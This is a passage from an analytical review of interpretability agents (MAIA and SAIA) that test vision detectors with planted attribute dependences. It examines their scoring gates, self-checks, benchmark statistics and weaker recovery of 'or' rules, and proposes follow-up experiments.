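$$C = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,s & \text{if only the object is present} \\ \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent.} \end{cases}$$

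A higher $\alpha$ therefore means a stronger dependence. This formula comes from a conference poster for an earlier workshop version of *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, and it resolves a contradiction in the full paper. The main text describes $\alpha$ as a multiplier on the score, which would make 0.9 a mild discount, but adds that higher values mean stronger reliance. An appendix labels $\alpha = 1.0$ "no discount", but the same list classes values up to 0.3 as small discounts and values above 0.5 as high discounts. The label was probably meant for $\alpha = 0$.

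The appendix also reports the discount's effect on the detectors' accuracy. With no discount, average accuracy was above 0.73 for every type of attribute. Small discounts lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Once the discount reached about 0.7, accuracy for the colour models was below 0.20.

The MAIA gate, by contrast, is all-or-nothing. Suppose Grounding DINO gives a clearly visible bird 0.8 and a half-hidden one 0.4. The different gates would then return these scores for a bird detector that relies on beaches:

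| Picture | All-or-nothing gate | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half-hidden bird on a beach | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Clear bird in a forest | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Half-hidden bird in a forest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Beach without a bird | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

At $\alpha = 0.9$ the gate is nearly all-or-nothing. The clear bird in the forest scores 0.08, which is within the random range for a picture with no bird. An agent can't tell from such a low score alone whether the beach is missing or Grounding DINO has failed to find the bird.

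At $\alpha = 0.5$, the clear bird in the forest scores the same as the half-hidden bird on the beach. If the forest bird's pose were slightly better, it would score higher, and an agent that compared only these two pictures would conclude that the detector responds more strongly to forests. To avoid this, the agent can average over several pictures of each kind, or edit the background of one picture without changing the bird.

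Even the softer gate is likely to keep counterexamples out of the exemplars. At $\alpha = 0.5$, no bird away from a beach can score more than 0.5. If the image collection contains enough clear pictures of birds on beaches, all the exemplars will show a beach. The agent has a good clue, but it still has to find out whether the beach affects the score or just happens to be there.

### How SAIA checks its conclusion

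SAIA begins with the same kind of loop as MAIA, using newer models. Its backbone was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DALL-E 3 generated its images. It can also edit an exemplar directly, which MAIA couldn't do. Once it reaches a conclusion, it goes through a further stage:

1. GPT-4o reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All twenty must include the object.
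2. DALL-E 3 generates the pictures, and the detector scores them.
3. If the scores match the predictions well enough, SAIA stops and reports its conclusion.
4. If they don't, SAIA receives the twenty pictures with their scores and ten exemplars. It lists new hypotheses and begins another round of experiments.

SAIA runs for at most ten rounds. If no conclusion has passed by then, it returns the one that best matched the detector's behaviour. Most runs took two to four rounds. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

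Because all twenty pictures in SAIA's check include the object, a description passes only if it picks out the examples of the object that the detector prefers. For a detector that responds only to birds on beaches, the ten low-scoring pictures also have to show birds, so the description "birds" would fail. The same description would score well in the *CoSy* benchmark, where the control pictures are ordinary photographs.

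When the check fails, the instructions present SAIA's conclusion as the hypothesis of "a fellow scientist". This may make SAIA more willing to drop it, though nobody seems to have tested the wording separately. SAIA does appear to move on from failed ideas. Its builders found that its hypotheses about a single detector had an average similarity of 0.073, lower than the 0.094 for the true descriptions of all 130 detectors, which cover many different objects.

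The poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows one run on a suit detector that relies on the wearer being a man. SAIA first tested black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. When it checked this conclusion, some suits in offices scored low and some suits elsewhere scored high. SAIA then tested the camera angle and the wearer's gender, and concluded instead that the detector relied on the wearer being a man. For the second check, the poster shows three images predicted to score high, which scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and three predicted to score low, which scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

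The first answer was a reasonable mistake, because many pictures of suits in offices show men. An agent without the check would have reported that answer.

### Predictive scores

SAIA was compared with other methods using a predictive test. The test uses ten generated pictures that should score high according to a description and ten that should score low. A threshold divides the detector's actual scores into high and low, and the predictiveness score is the share of the twenty pictures predicted correctly.

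An irrelevant description should score about 0.5 on this test, so the baseline for judging scores is 0.5, not zero. If the description has nothing to do with the detector's behaviour, the same fraction $p$ of both groups will score above the threshold. The expected number of correct predictions is then $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$ out of 20, whatever the threshold.

The researchers compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first was a MILAN-style method that uses only the exemplars. The second was a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's backbone and tools but without the self-check. The third ran ten such agents independently and kept the description with the highest predictiveness score.

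SAIA's average score rose over successive rounds at both $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ and ended above all three alternatives. Scores were lower throughout at $\alpha = 0.5$, and SAIA's took more rounds to level off. The improvement appeared for colours, settings, object states, age and gender.

The group of ten is the most informative comparison. An agent that guessed again after each failure, and stopped when a guess passed, would also improve from round to round without learning from its failures. But the group had ten attempts for each detector, and SAIA still did better, usually needing only two to four rounds. So the benefit seems to come from using the failed predictions, not just from extra attempts.

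### Why the right answer can fail the test

The researchers also scored each detector's true description and treated the result as an upper bound. SAIA's average scores approached this bound at both settings. The bound is a better reference than a perfect score of 1 because even the true description can make wrong predictions.

Suppose a score above 0.45 counts as high, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A half-hidden bird on a beach scores 0.40, which counts as low although the true description predicts high. Grounding DINO might give a very clear bird in a forest 0.95, which the gate reduces to 0.475. That counts as high although the true description predicts low. With one such picture in each group of ten, the true description is right for 18 of the 20 pictures, so it scores 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the forest bird would score only 0.095, which counts as low, and the true description would score 0.95.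 At either setting, DALL-E 3 can add errors by drawing the wrong background, and SigLIP can add more by misjudging the background.

Part of the gap between an agent's score and 1 therefore comes from the test. SAIA's self-check works in nearly the same way, so a few predictions can fail by chance even when its conclusion is right, leading it to investigate further. This should happen more often at $\alpha = 0.5$, and may be one reason why SAIA needed more rounds there. The damage is limited because SAIA returns its best-matching conclusion after ten rounds, which can be an earlier correct one.

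### The forced-choice results

The researchers also ran a forced-choice test in which GPT-4, instead of people, chose between SAIA's description and each alternative, with each comparison repeated ten times. At $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59, 60 and 62 percent of trials against the three alternatives. SAIA's advantage was smaller at $\alpha = 0.5$.

These leads are modest and less certain than the printed margins of ±0.02 to ±0.03 suggest. Those margins would be about right for 1,300 independent judgements, ten for each of 130 detectors. But repeated judgements of the same descriptions add little information, as with MAIA's human judges. If GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times for each detector, the margin would be about ±0.08, and a preference of 59 percent would be barely distinguishable from an even split.

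A rate of 60 percent also doesn't mean that SAIA was right about 60 percent of the detectors, because ties pull the rate towards one half. Let $x$ be the share of detectors for which only SAIA's description is clearly better, and suppose the two are equally good for the rest. SAIA's expected rate is then

$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{x}{2},$$

which gives $x = 0.2$ for a rate of 60 percent. So SAIA might have been better on a fifth of the detectors and tied on the others. Those ties could be cases where both methods found the attribute or where both missed it.

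A direct count would tell these apart, but the researchers published one only for ten additional detectors that each depend on two attributes. For the 130 main detectors, they report average scores and preference rates but not for how many of them SAIA named the planted attribute.

### When the dependence goes against a stereotype

SAIA scored lower on the counterfactual detectors than on their stereotypical counterparts. Its scores on the counterfactual detectors still improved with more rounds at both values of $\alpha$, so SAIA could make progress on unexpected dependences as well as familiar ones.

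The lower scores are a little surprising, because the exemplars should make the counterfactual detectors easier. The agent should notice if a tie detector's highest-scoring pictures all show women, but it could easily overlook the pattern if they all show men, since most people in ties are men.

SAIA's builders suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's assumptions narrowed the hypotheses it considered. The test pictures may also have contributed to the difference. If DALL-E 3 sometimes ignores a request for a woman in a tie and draws a man, even the correct description will lead to wrong predictions. Comparing how the true descriptions score on the two groups would show how much of the difference comes from the pictures.

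### Faulty and biased images

The researchers ran two tests of SAIA's resistance to bad images. In one, they replaced the prompt with an empty string in half of the calls to the image generator, so it returned unrelated images. SAIA noticed the problem in 80 percent of the corrupted trials, either during its experiments or in the self-check. It then ignored the bad images or changed its approach, for instance by editing an exemplar instead of generating a new image.

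This fault is fairly easy to detect. If SAIA prompts for a red bus and gets an unrelated picture, both the picture and the very low score show that something went wrong. A blue bus would be a better test, because the picture would still look relevant. The 80 percent figure measures how often SAIA detected the fault, not how often it then found the planted attribute.

The other experiment used a tie detector that relies on men. The researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependence on men every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men.

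That delay makes sense because if every person in the pictures is a man, every tie scores high and there is no difference to explain. SAIA can still get around this by asking for a woman explicitly, since the substitution affects only the phrase "a person", but it has to consider gender first. The problem also occurs without the substitution, because the generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

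The experiment covered only one detector, so it can't show how SAIA handles biased images in general. It suggests that the generator's ordinary bias should slow SAIA more on the stereotypical tie detector than on the counterfactual one. A lack of contrast in the images is therefore less likely to explain the lower counterfactual scores.

### A check that resembles the exam

SAIA's self-check and the predictive test are almost the same procedure. Both turn a description into ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, then compare those predictions with the detector's responses. SAIA therefore keeps revising its answer until it passes nearly the same test that is later used to evaluate it, which partly explains its high predictiveness scores.

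A single error could distort both the self-check and the predictive test. Suppose the image generator nearly always draws men when asked for suits in offices, and often draws women when asked for suits at a garden party. For the suit detector that relies on men, the wrong conclusion that it relies on corporate settings would then pass the self-check and score well on the predictive test.

Two other facts limit this worry. The researchers chose the best of the ten MAIA-style agents by predictiveness score, which gave that alternative some of the same advantage, although those agents couldn't revise their answers in response to the score. SAIA also led modestly on the forced-choice test, which uses the true description and needs no pictures.

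SAIA also examined two ordinary trained networks: CLIP, which matches images with text, and YOLOv8, an object detector. It concluded, for instance, that CLIP relies on traditional laboratory settings to recognise scientists. To check such conclusions, the researchers compared scores for pictures with and without the attributes SAIA had named, using both generated images and real photographs. The table gives the average score with the attribute, followed by the average without it.

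| Network and concept | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP: teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP: scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP: wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8: biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8: pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in photographs as in generated images, but their sizes change considerably. In photographs, the differences are larger for YOLOv8 and smaller for CLIP, where the one for wine glasses shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. The researchers consider the table strong support for SAIA's conclusions, which seems fair for YOLOv8 but too generous for the wine glasses. Because it isn't known which attributes either network relies on, the photographs can confirm that an attribute goes with higher scores but not that SAIA chose the right description of it.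 Repeating the comparison with photographs on the 130 planted-reliance models would test SAIA against a known answer, using images from outside its own toolkit.

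## Which kinds of selectivity agents recover and which they miss

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* counts outright successes in only one small experiment, on ten extra detectors that each depend on two attributes. It reports how often SAIA and the MAIA-style agent found both attributes, one or neither. This appears to be the only published result on planted vision units that separates "and" from "or".

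### Ten detectors with two attributes

The researchers chose five objects, gave each one two attributes, and built two versions of every set. One version returns a high score for the object only if both attributes are present, while the other does so if at least one is.

| Object | First attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | red | in a city |
| Tie | worn by a man | in an office |
| Bench | wooden | on a beach |
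| Vase | holding flowers | in a home |
| Apron | worn by a woman | in a kitchen |

The "or" detectors differ from MAIA's either-or neurons, which respond to either of two objects. Here the agent knows the object from the start and only has to find the attributes. These are the results, in numbers of detectors:

| Rule | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
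| "And" | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "Or" | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Or" | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |

On the "and" detectors, SAIA named nine of the ten attributes and the MAIA-style agent named four. On the "or" detectors, SAIA named three and the MAIA-style agent named two.

SAIA's builders credit its self-check for the "and" result. When SAIA proposes two attributes, the pictures that should score low include some with only one of them, so the check tests whether both are necessary. The MAIA-style agent had no such check and usually found only one of the two attributes. But SAIA also had up to ten rounds of experiments, and this comparison doesn't include the group of ten independent agents from the main benchmark, so extra attempts could explain some of the difference. SAIA beat that group on the 130 main detectors, which makes the self-check the likelier explanation.

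Most of the pairs also often appear together in ordinary photographs, such as men wearing ties in offices and vases of flowers in homes. This probably makes the "and" detectors easier to identify, because an agent that notices the man will probably think of the office too. A detector that responded only to green buses in the wilderness would be a harder test.

### How much five detectors can show

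With only five detectors of each kind, the uncertainty is large. An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

| Detectors on which the agent found both attributes | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

The firmest result is SAIA's lead on "and" detectors, where it recovered four of five and the MAIA-style agent recovered none. If the two agents were equally good and their ten runs independent, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 5 percent of the time. But both agents worked on the same five detectors, and SAIA alone succeeded on four. If either agent had been equally likely to win each of those four, the same agent would have won them all one time in eight. SAIA is probably better at "and" rules, but results from another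 five detectors could change that conclusion.

SAIA's own gap between "and" and "or" is weaker evidence. Suppose the rule made no difference, and shuffle the ten outcomes at random between the two groups. The chance of a split at least as uneven as four to one is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{1} + \binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{52}{252} \approx 0.21.$$

Counting attributes instead of complete answers uses more of the data. SAIA found nine attributes under "and" and three under "or", but a gap that large would arise in about 9 percent of shuffles, so the difference could still be chance. With ten detectors of each kind and the same rates of complete answers, eight for "and" and two for "or", the gap in complete answers would arise in about 2 percent of shuffles.

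The result also depends on a few judgements about wording. SAIA's builders don't explain how they decided whether a conclusion names an attribute. If a stricter judge had rejected one of the four "and" successes, the chance of a gap at least that large would have risen from 21 to 52 percent.

### Why a second alternative is easy to miss

If the gap is real, it isn't because "or" is harder to work out. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models on a machine with four objects, two of which could switch it on. Under the "and" rule the machine needed both of these objects, and under the "or" rule it needed only one. The models read about the machine in text and could put any combination of objects on it. GPT-5 fully solved 22 of 24 trials with "and" and all 24 with "or". Weaker models had much more trouble with "and". o4-mini solved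 6 "and" trials and 18 "or" trials, and DeepSeek's chat model solved 1 and 11. Human adults followed the same pattern, with 34 of 51 for "and" and 48 of 51 for "or".

This is the reverse of SAIA's result, and the logic of the rules explains it. An object that switches the machine on by itself is clearly a cause under "or", but when a pair works under "and", the cause could be the first object, the second, or the two together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that every agent solved the plain "and" and "or" rules in every run of a similar text task with five objects.

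In these text tasks, the agent has a list of all the possible causes and can test each one alone. SAIA has no list, so it has to propose attributes such as wood and beaches before it can test them, and every picture of a bench also shows a material, a shape and a setting. Giving SAIA four candidate attributes, two of them planted, would show how much of its difficulty comes from having to propose the right ones.

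One of the two explanations SAIA's builders offer is that the agent stops once it has found one attribute. This fits only one of SAIA's four "or" failures, because SAIA found neither attribute in the other three. It fits two of the MAIA-style agent's five.

The other explanation is that the agent settles on a feature that often occurs with the planted attributes. SAIA concluded that a detector of benches that are wooden or on a beach responded most strongly to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so they would often score high. This could account for all three complete failures, although this is the only one described in the SAIA paper.

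Both kinds of wrong answer are harder to refute under "or". Suppose SAIA hypothesizes that the detector responds to wooden benches. If the true rule is "wooden and on a beach", testing more wooden benches will expose the mistake, because most of them won't be on a beach and will score low. If the rule is "wooden or on a beach", every wooden bench will score high, so SAIA can discover the second attribute only by testing a bench that is on a beach but isn't wooden.

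Language models tend to avoid tests that could contradict their current guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing new triples. In the basic version of the task, GPT-4o proposed one triple that contradicted its current guess for every four that fitted it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, proposed two for every three. Models that tried more contradicting triples generally found more of the rules.

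SAIA's self-check forces it to test some cases that could contradict its conclusion, since ten of the twenty pictures should score low. But the check compares the average scores of the two groups, so one surprising picture has little effect. The next table shows the gap between the averages for three possible conclusions about the bench detectors, assuming that a bench scores 0.70 when the rule holds and 0.07 when it doesn't. For "wooden benches", one picture in each group of ten shows a beach. For "traditional park benches", eight of the ten park benches and two of the ten other benches are wooden, and none is on a beach.

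| SAIA's conclusion | Gap if the rule is "and" | Gap if the rule is "or" |
|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| "Wooden benches" | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| "Traditional park benches" | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Under "and", both wrong conclusions produce almost no gap, so SAIA has to keep looking. Under "or", the half-right conclusion does nearly as well as the correct one, and even the park benches might pass, depending on the threshold. The self-check is therefore good at finding a missing condition but not a missing alternative, which would explain why it helped so much more with "and".

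### What the exemplars leave out

The exemplars could also hide the second attribute. SAIA's tool returns the 15 ImageNet images with the highest scores. If a share $p$ of a unit's strong responses comes from a second concept, and the exemplars are independent draws from those responses, the chance that none of them shows it is

$$(1-p)^{15}.$$

If the second concept has a 10 percent share, the agent has about a 21 percent chance of starting with no sign of it. With a 5 percent share, the chance is 46 percent. Lowering the chance to 5 percent for a concept with a 10 percent share would take 29 exemplars.

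In practice the exemplars are the highest-scoring images rather than a random sample of strong responses, which can make the problem much worse. Take an either-or neuron for dogs and cars and a collection with 1,000 pictures of each. Suppose the detector's scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10, but average 0.70 for dogs and 0.60 for cars. The 15 exemplars would then contain 0.7 cars on average, and about half the time none, even though cars cause half of the neuron's responses. If the difference in average scores were slightly larger, cars would almost never appear.

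The exemplars do help with an "and" detector, because they normally show both attributes. ImageNet may add its own bias with the bench detectors, because its bench category is "park bench".

SAIA's instructions probably add to the difficulty, because they direct the agent to look for what the high-scoring images have in common, and one of its tools summarises what a set of images shares. This suits an "and" detector, but the high-scoring images of an "or" detector may not share either planted attribute, since some show wood and others show a beach. If SAIA looks for a feature that all of them share, it may well name backrests. Both sample answers in its instructions also give a single preference, whereas MAIA's instructions include an example that joins preferences with "OR".

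Each of the ten detectors scores only one object, so the way an either-or neuron averages its two scores can't explain these failures, though that averaging can also mislead an agent.

### Ways to find the second alternative

The SAIA paper suggests, but does not build or test, a hierarchical or tree-structured search that would force the agent to look for more than one attribute. For the bench detector, such a search might start a new branch once SAIA has established that wooden benches score high. That branch would use only metal, stone or plastic benches and vary everything else. Most would score about 0.07, so a metal bench on a beach, scoring 0.70, would stand out.

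The same idea would work for exemplars. After the agent gives its first answer, a program could remove the images that fit that answer and return the 15 highest-scoring images that remain. Without the dogs, the exemplars for the "dog or car" neuron would all show cars. *AnyBottle* uses a similar method to select concepts for a classifier. Each round adds the concept that best explains what the current selection gets wrong. Nobody seems to have tried this filtering of exemplars with an agent on planted units.

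An easier option is to change the instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts adapted from experiments on people. With one, the model takes a property of its last test and tries the opposite. With the other, it describes two rules at once, one for the number triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among models that reason at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent. For a photograph of a wooden bench in a park, trying the opposite could mean replacing the wood with metal and then the park with a beach. But the evidence comes from rules about numbers, whose properties are much easier to list than a photograph's.

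Another approach separates a neuron's meanings before describing them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, did this for neurons in three language models:

1. One agent reads the texts that activate the neuron most and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue.
2. A second agent breaks the explanation into single conditions.
3. A third groups similar conditions, so that each group stands for one meaning.
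4. A fourth rewrites the description of each group several times, using the neuron's activations to score each version.

NeuronScope found between two and six meanings per neuron on average, depending on the model and layer. The rewriting step raised the match between descriptions and activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It never added a meaning, so it could not recover any that were absent from the first texts. The neurons came from trained models, and their true number of meanings is unknown, so a neuron with five groups could have five meanings, or two that the method split too finely. Planted units would settle this, but NeuronScope has not been tested on them and leaves images to future work.

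*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable method for vision. It takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly, crops each to the region where the neuron responded, and sorts the crops into clusters. A model that matches images with text then picks up to two concepts per cluster from a fixed list. An image generator draws each concept, and the method keeps only those whose pictures reliably activate the neuron. Pictures of "curly dense coat" activated one neuron 98 percent of the time, but pictures of "small round beards" did so only 26 percent of the time, so the second concept was probably wrong. On one layer of a standard classifier, the concepts from this method activated their neurons 86 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method.

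Clustering should suit either-or neurons, because dogs and cars would fall into different groups. But with only twenty images, a concept with a 10 percent share would be absent from all of them about 12 percent of the time. Cropping would also cause problems for context-gated neurons such as "ball, if there is a hand". It would cut away most of the hand, and the method would then test pictures of balls, many without hands. Ji and colleagues evaluated their method on trained networks, including output neurons that each stand for one class, but not on units with planted combinations.

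### How strong the evidence is for each kind

The table ranks the kinds of selectivity by how well the published results support the claim that agents recover them.

| Kind of selectivity | Planted units tested | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept | 45 neurons | MAIA beat MILAN on the whole set, half of which consists of these |
| Strong dependence on one attribute | 130 detectors | SAIA's predictions came close to those of the true descriptions |
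| Weak dependence on one attribute | The same 130 | Lower scores and more rounds, but a similar improvement |
| Dependence that contradicts a common association | 30 of the 130 | Lower scores than for the matching stereotypes |
| Both of two attributes | 5 detectors | SAIA found both in 4, the MAIA-style agent in none |
| Either of two alternatives | 5 detectors and 24 neurons | SAIA found both in 1 detector, and the neurons have no separate result |

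MAIA must have done fairly well on single-concept neurons, at least compared with MILAN, a weak baseline. The evidence is indirect because the MAIA paper gives no results by type. Judges preferred MAIA to MILAN 73 percent of the time overall. If they had been evenly split on the single-concept neurons, they would have had to prefer MAIA about 97 percent of the time on the combined ones. It would be very strange for an agent to win almost every time on "dog, if there is a leash" but do no better than MILAN on "frog".

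The evidence on strong dependences is more direct because SAIA reports separate results for them on many detectors. But SAIA was given the object in advance, so the high ranking doesn't extend to MAIA's context-gated neurons, where the agent has to find both the object and its context.

The detectors that contradict an association rank above the "and" detectors because there are six times as many of them. SAIA may well do better on "and" rules, but four successes out of five can't establish that.

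The agents tested so far probably often miss alternatives, though the evidence does not show how often. SAIA succeeded in one case out of five, which alone is compatible with a true success rate as high as 72 percent. But the MAIA-style agent found no complete answer, and the LINE method can get stuck on one of a neuron's concepts. There is also a clear reason to expect the problem, since the exemplars and the self-check can both miss a second alternative.

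### Whether newer models would do better

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either planted set on a 2026 model. The results come from MAIA running on GPT-4V and SAIA running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both of those models are far behind current ones.

Newer models have also been used to describe units whose selectivity isn't known in advance. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to describe neurons in macaque visual cortex, working with networks that predict each neuron's response. The model read captions of the 15 images that activated a neuron most and the 15 that activated it least, then wrote a description without running any experiments of its own. In the visual area V4, pictures generated from these descriptions drove 96 percent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. That result is impressive,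 but a description can pass this test while missing part of a neuron's selectivity, as "dogs" would for a neuron that responds to dogs or cars.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), the closest test of recent agents as interpretability researchers, found a less favourable result. It gave ten agent configurations 20 tasks with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. The agents approached expert level at finding features that respond to a target concept but not to similar controls. They did much worse at using features to steer what the model writes, and remained well behind the experts overall. None of the tasks involved synthetic vision neurons.

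Better reasoning should help an agent choose its tests. GPT-5's results on the machine with four objects suggest that current models can work out "and" and "or" rules with little trouble once they have the right candidates. A stronger model might also realise that testing a neuron on 15 pictures of dogs doesn't rule out that it responds to cars.

Reasoning alone is less likely to fix mistakes in reading the pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The prompts were developed from questions that at least one model had got wrong,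 so error rates on ordinary pictures should be lower. But an agent looks at many pictures in one investigation, and if it misread 2 percent of them, a run with 50 pictures would contain one error on average.

An occasional error matters little if the agent tests several pictures of each kind, but testing more pictures won't correct a systematic error. For example, a model that regularly overlooks a thin strip of sky behind a bridge will still wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to bridges without sky.

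Letting a model work as an agent, with tools and many steps, removes only some of these errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared recent models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an agent loop on 387 visual tasks. The loop reduced misidentified objects or people from 181 cases to 147, and misread orientation from 117 to 93. It hardly changed how often models mistook things that overlap in the picture for things that line up in space, with 102 cases without the loop and 101 with it. Longer investigations weren't more reliable. With Fable 5.1, the agent took a median of 65 steps on tasks it got wrong and 54 on those it got right.

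Rerunning the tests on the planted units would be affordable. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), running MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 real neurons cost $65 for one classifier and $116 for another. At those prices, testing all 88 synthetic neurons would cost between about $60 and $100. Testing SAIA's 140 detectors would cost at most about $420 at the original $3 per full run. But the lists of planted concepts and attributes are now public, so newer models may have memorised them, as happened with the published circuits that Haklay and colleagues used. New pairs of attributes would avoid this, and adding more than five of each kind would also show whether the gap between "and" and "or" is real.
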